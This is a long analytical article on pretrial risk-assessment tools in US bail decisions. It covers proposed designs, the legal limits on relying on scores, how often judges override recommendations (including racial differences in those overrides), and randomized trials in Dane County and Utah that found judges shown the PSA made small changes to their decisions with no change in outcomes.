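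Faddoul and colleagues report that the Judicial Council of California, which would have had to list the approved instruments, worried that only the PSA seemed to meet the bill's requirements. If so, one foundation's formula might have determined who had to wait for a judge across the most populous state.

### Sending the uncertain cases to the judge

Both programs divide the work by risk, with a judge seeing the people who score higher. Faddoul and colleagues propose dividing it by certainty instead. Their design, the Handoff Tree, uses a series of questions, such as whether the defendant is over 33 and how many court dates he has missed, to place him in a group of similar past defendants who were released. If most of that group behaved alike, the software gives the judge a prediction. Otherwise it gives none, and the judge decides from the other information available.

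In one hypothetical example, nearly everyone aged 33 to 60 with no previous missed court dates appeared in court, so a new defendant who fits that description gets a confident prediction. Among people under 33 with one missed date, some appeared and others didn't. The judge could ask a defendant in this younger group why he missed court, and might find a cause that is easy to fix.

The software would make no recommendations, and every prediction would come with an error rate. In the example, the "high risk" label for people with four or more missed court dates is wrong 60 percent of the time. Faddoul and colleagues hope that a judge who sees this figure will hesitate to order jail. On Albright's scale, the Handoff Tree would give judges a score for some defendants and no score for others, and the judge would still decide every case.

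The design has a weakness because it treats the risk for a divided group as unknown. If 4,000 of 10,000 similar people missed court, the risk is 40 percent and the estimate is precise. A judge whose threshold for supervision is 25 percent would want that figure, but the software would withhold it if it classified the group as divided. The example is also inconsistent, since a group in which 60 percent came to court still gets a confident "high risk" label. Someone has to decide how evenly a group must be split before the software withholds its estimate, and Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that such settings involve political or ethical judgments. They drafted the design but did not test it with judges.

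The proposal also assumes that the judge can get information the software lacks. That is reasonable if a lawyer is present and there is time for questions, but in a 30-second hearing without a lawyer, the judge may guess.

### How much a formula may decide

Automatic release raises fewer constitutional problems than automatic detention would, because due process requires the government to follow fair procedures, including a proper hearing, before it takes away someone's liberty. The hearing described in *Salerno* let defendants question the government's witnesses, but defendants cannot cross-examine a score. Someone whom Kentucky releases on recognizance, however, loses nothing by not seeing a judge.

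Automatic release partly shares this problem, because it also determines who has to wait. Under Kentucky's program, people with totals of 8 or more stay in jail until an officer reaches a judge, which can take up to 24 hours. The score is part of the reason they are held during that time. California's bill would have done the same to people with high scores.

The principle for scores that judges see comes from a sentencing case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from a company's secret formula, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

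It is hard to tell from a judge's order whether the score informed the decision or determined it. Travis's judge listed six grounds for detention, including the recommendation. If the judge would have released him without it, the recommendation determined the outcome even though it was only one of the reasons given. An appeals court can read the other reasons but can't tell from them what the judge would have done without the score. A court applying a rule against relying "solely" on a score, such as the one in Illinois, faces the same problem.

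Another objection is that the law promises an individual decision, while a score describes a group. In *State v. Lopez Carrera*, the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that judges must assess each defendant's own conduct, history and characteristics, and that the state's bail law does not "cede control over pretrial release decisions to outside agencies". The case was about immigration rather than risk scores, but opponents of delegation could use the same argument against an agency that runs a formula.

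In *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL*, Dalakian (2018) calls individualized assessment a "legal fiction". Dalakian, who had worked at New York's Legal Aid Society, quotes a New York judge who could "get a sense that this defendant is just going to take a hike". The state's statute listed the factors the judge was supposed to consider, and a hunch was not one of them. Such a hunch draws on earlier defendants, so it may be no more individual than a score. Dalakian supports experimenting with risk instruments, with safeguards.

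This reply is fair, but it applies better to scores than to every recommendation. Travis's scores reflected his own clean record. The rule that turned them into a recommendation against release depended only on the charge, and would have produced the same recommendation for anyone accused of first-degree robbery. A judge who wanted to treat Travis as an individual had more reason to trust the scores than the recommendation.

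Access to the formula is the easiest of the disputes to settle by statute. Illinois requires that the defence lawyer receive the information and scoring system used to produce the score, and it allows the defendant to challenge the tool's validity with evidence. A defendant without a lawyer could make little use of these rights, but Illinois courts must also appoint one early enough for lawyer and defendant to talk before the first appearance.

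The PSA's points are public, so a lawyer can recalculate a score. But Faddoul and colleagues complain that neither the data nor the statistical model behind the points was public, which makes it hard to dispute the decision to add three points for a pending charge rather than two. They suspect that the foundation wanted to protect its product from competitors and criticism.

Often a lawyer needs something much simpler, such as the definition of a term. The dispute in Mercedes's case was over the meaning of "pending charge", and the New Jersey justices were not sure that the judge or either side had the official definition at the hearing. That definition supported Mercedes. The state's court administrators have since posted it on the judiciary's website.

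The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classes AI that helps judges apply the law to the facts of a case as high-risk, so developers will have to document how it works, test its accuracy, and design it so that its users can understand and override its output. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2, 2027.

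## How often judges depart from the recommendation

Between 2021 and 2023, New York City judges rejected 17 percent of the recommendations for release on recognizance in misdemeanor cases and 70 percent in violent felony cases. A decision that is more lenient or harsher than the recommendation is called an override. Override rates elsewhere vary just as widely, and in one large county most overrides were more lenient than the recommendation.

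### Kentucky after 2011

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study how Kentucky judges responded to the recommendations against money bail that began in June 2011. Judges changed how they set bail considerably, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly, probably in part because many of the defendants spared money bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

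Judges returned to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that small gain had disappeared, according to The Intercept. It also reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. A judge could justify money bail with a couple of words to the pretrial officer, so going back to the old practice took almost no effort.

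Judges may also have had reason to retreat, because Stevenson found that missed court dates and new arrests rose along with releases. The state also replaced its instrument in 2013, so judges in 2016 saw different scores from the ones judges saw in 2011. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of risk instruments depend crucially on how judges use them. A county that assumes judges will follow an instrument will probably overestimate how many jail beds it will free.

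Agreement fell similarly in New York City. When the city's current instrument recommended release on recognizance in a violent felony case, judges agreed 44 percent of the time until mid-March 2020, 33 percent in the last quarter of that year, and 30 percent in 2023. But the pandemic and several changes to the state's bail law came in the same years, so the decline can't be attributed to habit alone.

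### New York City, charge by charge

The New York figures come from *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), which compared the recommendation with the judge's decision in 251,917 cases. The city's instrument gives each person a score from 0 to 25, and a higher score means a better chance of attending every court date. Depending on the score, the judge gets a recommendation for release on recognizance, a recommendation against it, or advice to consider all options. Judges get that advice in only 4 percent of cases, and no decision in those cases can count as an override.

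| Charge | Share with a recommendation for release on recognizance | Judge followed it | Judge followed a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |

In felony cases, judges often overrode lenient recommendations but almost never strict ones. Of every 100 people charged with a violent felony, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 79, and judges ordered something stricter for about 55 of them. Judges released fewer than one of the 100 on recognizance against the recommendation.

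The judges responded to the facts behind the score, even if they did not respond to the score itself. Among people charged with a violent felony and recommended for release on recognizance, judges granted it to 39 percent of those with a perfect score of 25, 29 percent of those with a 23 or 24, and 17 percent of those with a 19 to 22. Most of those with a perfect score did not get it, although an earlier study of the instrument found that 96 percent of released people with that score came to every court date.

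How often judges followed the recommendation also depended on the type of violent felony. They followed 48 percent of the recommendations for release on recognizance when the charge was assault, but only 11 percent when it involved a gun or another weapon. Goh and colleagues cite research in which people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to come to court. Since return to court is the only thing a New York judge may try to secure, on that evidence judges had the least reason to be strict in weapons cases, where they were strictest. They were probably worried about danger. The statute has contributed to the confusion, because since 2022 it has required judges in all cases to consider any history of gun use or possession, and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm, without specifying how either relates to attendance.

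Boroughs differed most on nonviolent felonies. When the tool recommended release on recognizance in those cases, Bronx judges granted it 72 percent of the time, Brooklyn judges 58 percent, and judges in the other three boroughs between 39 and 43 percent. Bronx judges were more lenient than their colleagues whatever the recommendation was, so the higher figure doesn't show that they trusted the tool more. When it recommended against release on recognizance, they granted it anyway in a third of nonviolent felony cases, compared with 3 to 9 percent in the other boroughs.

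Goh and colleagues warn that they could not tell whether a judge had looked at the recommendation. A judge who ignores it but tends to release people accused of misdemeanors will still make the recommended decision most of the time.

### Two studies from the Southeast

*Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Casey and colleagues, 2022) examines a large southeastern county that had adopted the Virginia instrument. Judges there followed the recommendation in fewer than half of cases and tended to choose stricter conditions or money bail instead. After the county adopted the instrument, people did not spend less time in jail, and release without money did not become more common. Copp and colleagues attribute this largely to judges' use of discretion.

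Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people from 2017 and 2018 in a large southeastern county that used the PSA. Their study appeared in Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024). Judges followed the pretrial officer's recommendation in 53 percent of cases, a rate similar to that in the county Copp and colleagues studied, but the direction of their departures was nearly the reverse.

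| Officer's recommendation | Judge detained | Judge released |
|---|---|---|
| Detain (6,619 people) | 2,984 | 3,635 |
| Release (1,867 people) | 352 | 1,515 |

Of the 3,987 overrides, 91 percent were more lenient than the recommendation. Judges released 55 percent of the people officers wanted detained, and detained 19 percent of those officers wanted released.

A PSA release matrix normally contains no advice to detain anyone, but officers in this county could enter such advice in their data system. They recommended detention for 78 percent of people, including more than half of those with the lowest possible score for a new arrest. So the judges may have been rejecting the officers' caution rather than the instrument's forecast. The judges' detention rates rose with the scores, from 14 percent of people who scored 1 for a new arrest to 52 percent of those who scored 4 and 71 percent of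 those who scored 6. A judge can therefore disagree with half of the recommendations and still decide largely in line with the scores.

The county had only recently adopted the PSA. The researchers had poor data on release conditions, so they could compare only release with detention. The study reports in one place that felonies made up about two-thirds of the cases and in another that misdemeanors did, so its comparison of the two is hard to trust.

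### Why most overrides are harsher

That county is an exception. Officials who depart from a recommendation typically choose something more restrictive, according to the Federal Probation study's review of earlier research.

The direction of judges' departures depends partly on which recommendation is most common. A judge who disagrees with the mildest option can only be stricter. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for about 90 percent of defendants, and New York's instrument recommends release on recognizance for 88 percent, so nearly all departures in those places had to be stricter than the recommendation. In the southeastern county that used the PSA, officers recommended detention for most people, and nearly all departures were more lenient.

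New York judges accepted 96 percent of the strict recommendations in violent felony cases and only 30 percent of the lenient ones. Explaining that difference requires looking at what leads judges to override a recommendation, because arithmetic can't account for it.

Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 cases in the virtual detention hearings of a single New Jersey courtroom and recorded the reasons judges gave for departing from PSA recommendations. Departures were common. Most defendants were either jailed or placed under the strictest monitoring, including many whom the PSA classified as lower risk. The factors that predicted a departure fit focal concerns theory, which comes from sentencing research. According to this theory, judges who are short of time and information look mainly at how blameworthy and how dangerous a person seems, and at practical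 constraints. A risk score covers only part of dangerousness and doesn't measure blameworthiness.

These were already hard cases, because New Jersey holds a detention hearing only when a prosecutor asks for one, usually after seeing something alarming in the file. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (2021) examined a broader random sample of 372 New Jersey hearings in two courts. Prosecutors asked for something other than the recommended monitoring in 16 percent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests and increased the supervision. So some of the overrides that researchers attribute to judges began as requests from prosecutors.

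*Judicial Reasonings & Decision-Making*, Ahmadirouzbahani's dissertation based on observing New Jersey detention hearings, also found significant differences between counties in how judges explained their departures. The judges it studied lacked information about defendants' needs outside their criminal records, and that information might have supported a milder order.

In the southeastern county that used the PSA, the odds that a judge would detain someone against a recommendation to release rose by 64 percent with each extra point on the new-arrest score. Those odds were also about four times as high for property, public order and violent charges as for drug charges, so violence was not the judges' only concern.

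New York judges were likewise less willing to follow a recommendation for release on recognizance when the person had recent warrants, a conviction in the past year, a pending case or no current address. Goh and colleagues say that judges overrated these facts, which the score already included, but this may be too harsh. People who score 19 and 25 get the same recommendation, though the person with a 19 is more likely to miss court. A judge who wants more certainty than the instrument's designers did will treat the two differently because he or she is applying a stricter threshold, not counting a conviction twice. The judges' treatment of people with a perfect score and a violent charge is harder to defend. The instrument already requires a higher score for a clear recommendation to release when the charge is a violent felony, even though such defendants return to court more reliably than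 others.

The risk to a judge of overriding a recommendation also depends on whether the judge releases or jails the person. If a judge releases someone against advice and the person commits a serious crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when a jailed person would have behaved. Albright argues that a visible mistake harms a judge less if the judge followed the recommendation, but a judge who jails someone against the recommendation has little need of that protection.

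### What judges say they do

Judges say they follow the instruments more often than these records suggest. A 2019 national survey reached 171 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff who work with the PSA in 30 places. Of the judges, 63 percent said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendation. A third of the judges also named the loss of their discretion as a weakness of the PSA, although they are free to reject its advice.

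Since more judges decided in line with the recommendation than agreed with the scores, at least 16 percent must often have done what the recommendation called for without often agreeing with the score behind it. Some may have thought the score was wrong but the recommended conditions were reasonable. Others may have gone along with the recommendation because they thought they were expected to, like one of the judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed.

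The gap between the survey and the court records may be smaller than it looks, because "often" is vague and most cases are minor. Two-thirds of the New York cases were misdemeanors. Across the three charge levels combined, judges there followed about 70 percent of recommendations for release on recognizance. A judge with that record could truthfully answer "often", even after rejecting most of the recommendations in violent felony cases.

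Judges may also count a decision as following the instrument when they only considered it. According to the Federal Probation study's summary of the survey, 80 percent of judges said the PSA always or often informs their decision, which could include decisions to reject its recommendation. In DeMichele and colleagues' interviews in three early-adopting courts, the judges who liked the PSA best tended to see it as confirming what they had already decided, and thought it would be useful to younger and less experienced colleagues. One of these judges would still override it if the defendant had a known mental health problem or faced a weapons charge, explaining that the judge's job was to "connect those dots that a pretrial services report does not understand."

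A judge who thinks this way will remember agreements with the tool as proof that it works and overrides as exceptions that any sensible person would make. There can be many such exceptions. Weapons charges are common, and New York judges overrode almost nine out of ten recommendations for release on recognizance in weapons cases.

The judges who answered may not have been typical either, since those who complete a survey about the PSA are probably more interested in it than those who don't. Judges vary widely in how often they follow recommendations. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Most of the court records also come from different places and years than the survey. Nobody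 has compared judges' answers with their own decisions on a large scale, so it is unclear how much of the gap is self-deception.

### Unequal overrides

Even when an instrument gives Black and white defendants the same recommendations, their outcomes can differ if judges override more often for one group. An earlier study by Albright, published in 2019 and described in The Intercept, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the recommendation and set money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges seemed to read "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as higher risk when the defendant was Black. A middle category is more open to such differences in interpretation than "low" or "high."

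A statewide difference of this kind can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants at moderate risk, and its judge overrides the recommendation for 20 percent of each group. A second county has 50 of each, and its judge overrides the recommendation for 60 percent of each group. Across both counties, 48 of 140 white defendants (34 percent) lose the benefit of the recommendation, compared with 32 of 60 Black defendants (53 percent), because a larger share of the Black defendants are in the county with the stricter judge.

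Albright found both kinds of difference in Kentucky. Judges in counties with a larger white population were more likely to follow lenient recommendations than judges in counties with a larger Black population. Individual judges were also more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Persuading judges in the stricter counties to follow the recommendations would narrow the gap between counties, but it would not narrow the gap within individual judges' cases unless judges also changed how they interpret the same score for Black and white defendants.

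Stevenson found that the 2011 reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends. This is consistent with Albright, who studied whether judges imposed money bail rather than who stayed in jail. Judges may also have set money bail more often for Black defendants before 2011, in which case unequal overrides would have preserved an existing gap rather than created a new one.

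In violent felony cases, New York's instrument recommended release on recognizance at nearly identical rates for Black (78 percent), Hispanic (78 percent) and white (77 percent) defendants, but the judges' responses were very different.

| Violent felony cases with a recommendation for release on recognizance | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge granted it | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or ordered detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

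When Goh and colleagues then compared defendants with similar charges, criminal histories, housing and other characteristics, the gap between Black and white defendants in release on recognizance shrank from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail and detention shrank from 15 points to 6. About half of the difference therefore reflects characteristics that judges count against defendants of any race but that are more common among Black defendants.

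The remaining gap could be due to racial bias, but the data can't prove it. They recorded only broad types of charge, with robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping in one category, and lacked most of what a judge hears about the alleged offence. The part of the gap that other factors explain doesn't show that the system is fair either. If judges give too much weight to old convictions, and policing and court decisions have led to Black people being convicted more readily, the extra weight falls mainly on Black defendants even when judges apply it to everyone.

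A single agreement rate can hide racial differences in how judges override recommendations. In the southeastern county that used the PSA, judges followed the recommendation for 53 percent of people of color and 54 percent of white people. But the study's published counts show that each kind of override differed by race. When officers recommended release, judges detained 21 percent of people of color and 11 percent of white people. When officers recommended detention, judges released 54 percent of people of color and 64 percent of white people. Both differences favor white defendants, but they cancel out in the overall rate because officers recommended detention for a larger share of people of color (80 percent, against 66 percent). When the researchers took scores and charges into account, neither kind of override differed significantly by race, so much of the gap may come from differences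 in the cases rather than from how judges responded to race.

### Comparing override rates

The override rate depends on the matrix as well as the judge, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that judges trust the instrument. Suppose a judge always releases the 60 least risky of every 100 defendants and detains the rest. If the matrix recommends release for 90 of them, the judge makes 30 overrides, all harsh. If it recommends release for 60, the judge makes none. If it recommends release for only 22, as the officers in the southeastern county did, the judge makes 38, all lenient. The judge's decisions are the same in all three cases, and officials could cut the override rate to zero by rewriting the matrix to match them.

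The rate also depends on what researchers count as a departure. Goh and colleagues included supervised release when the recommendation was release on recognizance. On that definition, New York judges overrode 70 percent of such recommendations in violent felony cases. If only bail and detention counted, the figure would be 41 percent. The study of the southeastern county recorded only whether the person was released, so even release under the strictest supervision would count as agreement with a recommendation to release.

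The measured departure rate also depends on whether the judge's decision is compared with the instrument's recommendation or the pretrial officer's. Officers can override the instrument before the judge sees the file, as Riley describes. If the matrix recommends release but the officer recommends jail, a judge who orders jail has followed the officer and overridden the matrix. Researchers who have only one of the two recommendations may not notice the difference.

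The choice of cases can also change the figure. The New York data leave out people who received a ticket to appear in court later, because nobody assesses them. In 2022 they made up 24 percent of those charged with misdemeanors or the lowest class of felony. The police had already chosen not to hold them, and judges would probably have released most of them too. Including them would have raised the agreement rate without any change in what judges do.

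Cook County, Illinois, has had a similar dispute over how to interpret its figures. WTTW's *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) covers a report, based on the work of volunteer observers, that criticised judges for jailing people with low scores. The chief judge's office replied that judging the law's consistency by such a percentage was misleading because there is no quota for detention or release. The objection has some merit, since a low score in Illinois is not a recommendation to release. But gun possession accounted for 67.1 percent of the cases the observers documented, and New York's judges were also least willing to accept a recommendation for release on recognizance in gun cases.

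## What randomized trials found when judges were shown the score

To find out whether a recommendation changes judges' decisions, researchers must compare similar cases with and without one. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab set up this comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, and later in Utah. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues call the Dane County study the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

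### An even or odd case number

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a Dane County clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. The judge, prosecutor, and public defender received the PSA printout only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The researchers obtained scores for both groups, so they knew what the judge would have seen in the odd-numbered cases.

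*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that typically lasted three to seven minutes. The judge had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, heard from both lawyers, and could look up court records on a computer. The main choice was between a signature bond, which let the person go home without paying, and cash bail. Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was so burdensome that nobody used it. A judge who wanted to keep someone in jail set high cash bail instead.

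Comparing the years before and after the PSA arrived would have been misleading, because the county was making many other changes. It had shortened the wait for a first hearing, and during the trial it stopped requiring drug tests of everyone under supervision and began texting them reminders of court dates. These changes affected even-numbered and odd-numbered cases alike.

### Small changes in decisions, none in outcomes

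The first results covered 1,891 people whose cases began in the trial's first 12 months, and counted only each person's first case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
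| Signature bond recommended and ordered | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail ordered | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond ordered | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail recommended and ordered | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1 percent) without the printout and in 232 of 948 cases (24.5 percent) with it. Seeing the PSA therefore lowered the disagreement rate by 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

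The judge followed both kinds of recommendation more often when shown the PSA. When the recommendation was cash bail, the share of people who got it rose from 43 to 52 percent. When it was a signature bond, the share rose from 85 to 89 percent. These changes almost cancelled out, and about 75 percent of people got a signature bond whether or not the judge saw the PSA. This is why accounts of the trial sound inconsistent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the overall effect on decisions negligible, which is true of the average, but the PSA did affect who had to pay.

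The final results cover all 30 months and follow people for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people with a new-arrest score of 5, the same score as the 21-year-old shoplifter.

| Decision for people with a new-arrest score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
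| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The printout would have made a judge more likely to require cash bail from the shoplifter, though probably not a large amount. Judges treated people with low scores somewhat more leniently.

A new arrest followed in 28 percent of cases where the judge saw the PSA and 27 percent where the judge did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly. Jail days may have stayed the same because most of the extra bail at score 5 was in small amounts, and because people with lower scores had less to pay.

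Greiner and colleagues found that, at least in the first year, the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case when the judge had the printout, as reformers had hoped. This is an improvement if the earlier variation was arbitrary, but not if it reflected real differences between defendants that the score leaves out.

In the first-year data, Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men. Judges gave signature bonds to 79 percent of women when they didn't see the PSA and 84 percent when they did. But the data included only 400 women, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

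### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

The PSA could have improved the judge's decisions even though outcomes were identical. For example, the judge may have set bail for fewer people who didn't need it, with the same number of arrests. This is difficult to test. Among people whose judge had no PSA, 30 percent of those with a signature bond had a new arrest, compared with 22 percent of those with cash bail, according to counts published by Imai and colleagues. Cash bail may have prevented some arrests, partly by keeping people in jail, or the judge may have set it for the wrong people. To find out, researchers would need to know what the people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which nobody can observe.

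Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes get recorded. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system people want to improve.

A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Researchers can count the first kind of error. They cannot identify individual cases of the second, but a randomized trial can show whether the PSA made such cases more or less common.

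The method starts from everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets one, and shows up in the data as a success, or gets unnecessary bail. Because cases were assigned at random, such people should make up about the same share of the group whose judges saw the PSA score and the group whose judges did not. If the PSA group has a higher share of visible successes, it must have a lower share of unnecessary bail, by the same amount.

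| Decision and outcome | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Visible successes rose by 0.7 percentage points, so unnecessary bail fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell by 1.1 points. Altogether, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, so the PSA could have made the judge's decisions somewhat better or worse. The method estimates only the difference in unnecessary bail between the two groups, not the amount in either one.

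Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this method, applied it to slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' records. They too found no significant change, whether the outcome was a new arrest, a violent arrest or a missed court date. The PSA also did not clearly make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The method counts bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have been arrested again if released on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. Triage scores are meant to correct for this, but they require stronger assumptions.

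### The judge against the table

The same data can partly show what would have happened if the county had followed the recommendation in every case. No court did this, so the comparison relies on cases in which the judge's decision differed from the table's recommendation.

Among the 943 people whose judge had no PSA, following the table would have meant cash bail for 195 to whom the judge gave signature bonds. Their outcomes are known. Suppose that 130 of them stayed out of trouble and 65 had a new arrest. Following the table would also have meant signature bonds for 89 people for whom the judge set bail. Nobody knows how many of those 89 would have had a new arrest, and the number could be anywhere from 0 to 89.

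| Change if the court had followed the table | If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble | If all 89 would have had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary bail | 41 more | 130 more |
| Signature bond followed by a new arrest | 65 fewer | 24 more |
| All mistakes | 24 fewer | 154 more |

In this example, the table sets more unnecessary bail no matter what the 89 would have done, but it might make more or fewer mistakes overall. Statisticians call the two extremes bounds. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow these bounds by using defendants' records and combining the two random groups, since an outcome missing in one group may be known for similar people in the other.

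The published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that following the table would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear reduction in new arrests among people on signature bonds. For defendants who were not white, following the table would also have led to significantly more mistakes in total.

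Whether the judge or the table is better then depends on how bad each mistake is. The data favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios they don't show which is better, and they don't favour the table at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. An official who considers a new arrest four times as bad as unnecessary bail has a ratio of 0.25, so the trial doesn't show which that official should prefer. When the outcome is a new violent arrest, the data favour the judge at ratios of 0.35 and above, according to the 2024 version. Such arrests are rare, so nearly all bail counts as unnecessary.

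The comparison tests Dane County's threshold for recommending cash bail as much as the PSA's formula. The table recommended cash bail for 36 percent of the people whose judge had no PSA, while the judge set it for 25 percent. A rule that recommends bail more often will usually recommend more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as well as the judge does. A table with a higher threshold might have matched the judge or done better. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied did worse than the algorithm, so the Dane County result does not show that judges generally outperform algorithms.

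Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The best simple rule was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even that rule would have cut mistakes about new arrests by only one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

They also tried replacing the judge with a language model, Llama 3. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, described the risks on both sides and gave it the facts that go into the PSA. Its decisions would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's in every group of defendants. This is an early result. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and it was not given the officer's account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments. The prompt also did not specify how much risk was too much, which left the threshold up to the model.

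### Harsher judges in Utah

The Utah trial took place in the four counties where judges made the first decision online, without a hearing. It randomly assigned defendants to have a PSA in their file or not, and kept them in the same group for any later arrests. *Triage Score* analyses 9,855 cases, again using only each person's first case. The table below gives shares of all cases in each group, with the last row calculated from the others.

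| Recommendation and decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance recommended and ordered | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release on recognizance recommended, cash bail ordered | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Something stricter recommended, release on recognizance ordered | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Something stricter recommended, cash bail ordered | 29.0% | 30.3% |

In the first group, where judges could not see the PSA, it recommended release on recognizance in 66.0 percent of cases. Judges ordered that release in 13.3 percent of all cases, matching about 20 percent of the recommendations. When judges could see the PSA, it recommended release on recognizance in 64.1 percent of cases and they followed it in 18.0 percent, or about 28 percent of the recommendations. Seeing the PSA raised the match rate by two-fifths, but judges still rejected nearly three out of four recommendations for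 release. Their decisions matched stricter recommendations about 85 percent of the time with or without the PSA.

Overall agreement rose by about six percentage points in Utah, much as it did in Dane County. But the share of people released on recognizance also rose in Utah, from 18.3 to 23.6 percent, whereas the share with a signature bond stayed the same in Dane County. Dane County's table was stricter than its judge and Utah's was far more lenient than its judges, which probably explains the difference. A county that introduces the PSA to get more people out of jail therefore needs a table more lenient than its judges, and even then most judges may not follow it.

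The extra releases in Utah came with little or no rise in new arrests. The paper gives the share of people with a new arrest within two years for each combination of recommendation and decision. The average of those shares, weighted by the number of cases, is about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures can't show whether the judges were right to reject so many recommendations for release. Among people recommended for release in the group without the PSA, 14.0 percent of those given cash bail were arrested again, against 9.8 percent of those released on recognizance. The judges may have seen something worrying in the officer's account, or bail may have made some people more likely to be arrested again. To separate these possibilities, Imai and his co-authors used a language model to help adjust for what the officers had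 written. Their conclusion depends on values, because the more harm officials attribute to cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA are preferable.

The Utah results leave out some people with records in other states, because the software could not read those records and produced no score.

### Why outcomes in Dane County did not change

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates varied little with the score. If people who score 5 miss court about as often as people who score 2, moving bail from one group to the other will achieve little.

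The other explanation is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. Griffin and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of defendants would behave the same on a signature bond as under cash bail, and that only about 5 percent would get into trouble on a signature bond but not under cash bail. Albright estimated a similar share for new arrests in Kentucky and a higher one for missed court dates.

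The trial could hardly have found an effect on arrests, because bail prevents so few of them. For every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5, the PSA led the judge to set bail for 13 more. If bail keeps 5 percent of those 13 from being arrested, it prevents 0.65 arrests. To detect such a small difference reliably, a trial would need about 75,000 people with that score in each group.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the PSA sorts people badly, a better tool might help. If bail hardly affects behaviour, no tool can improve outcomes by changing who must post it, and the county could set bail less often without much risk to the public or the courts.

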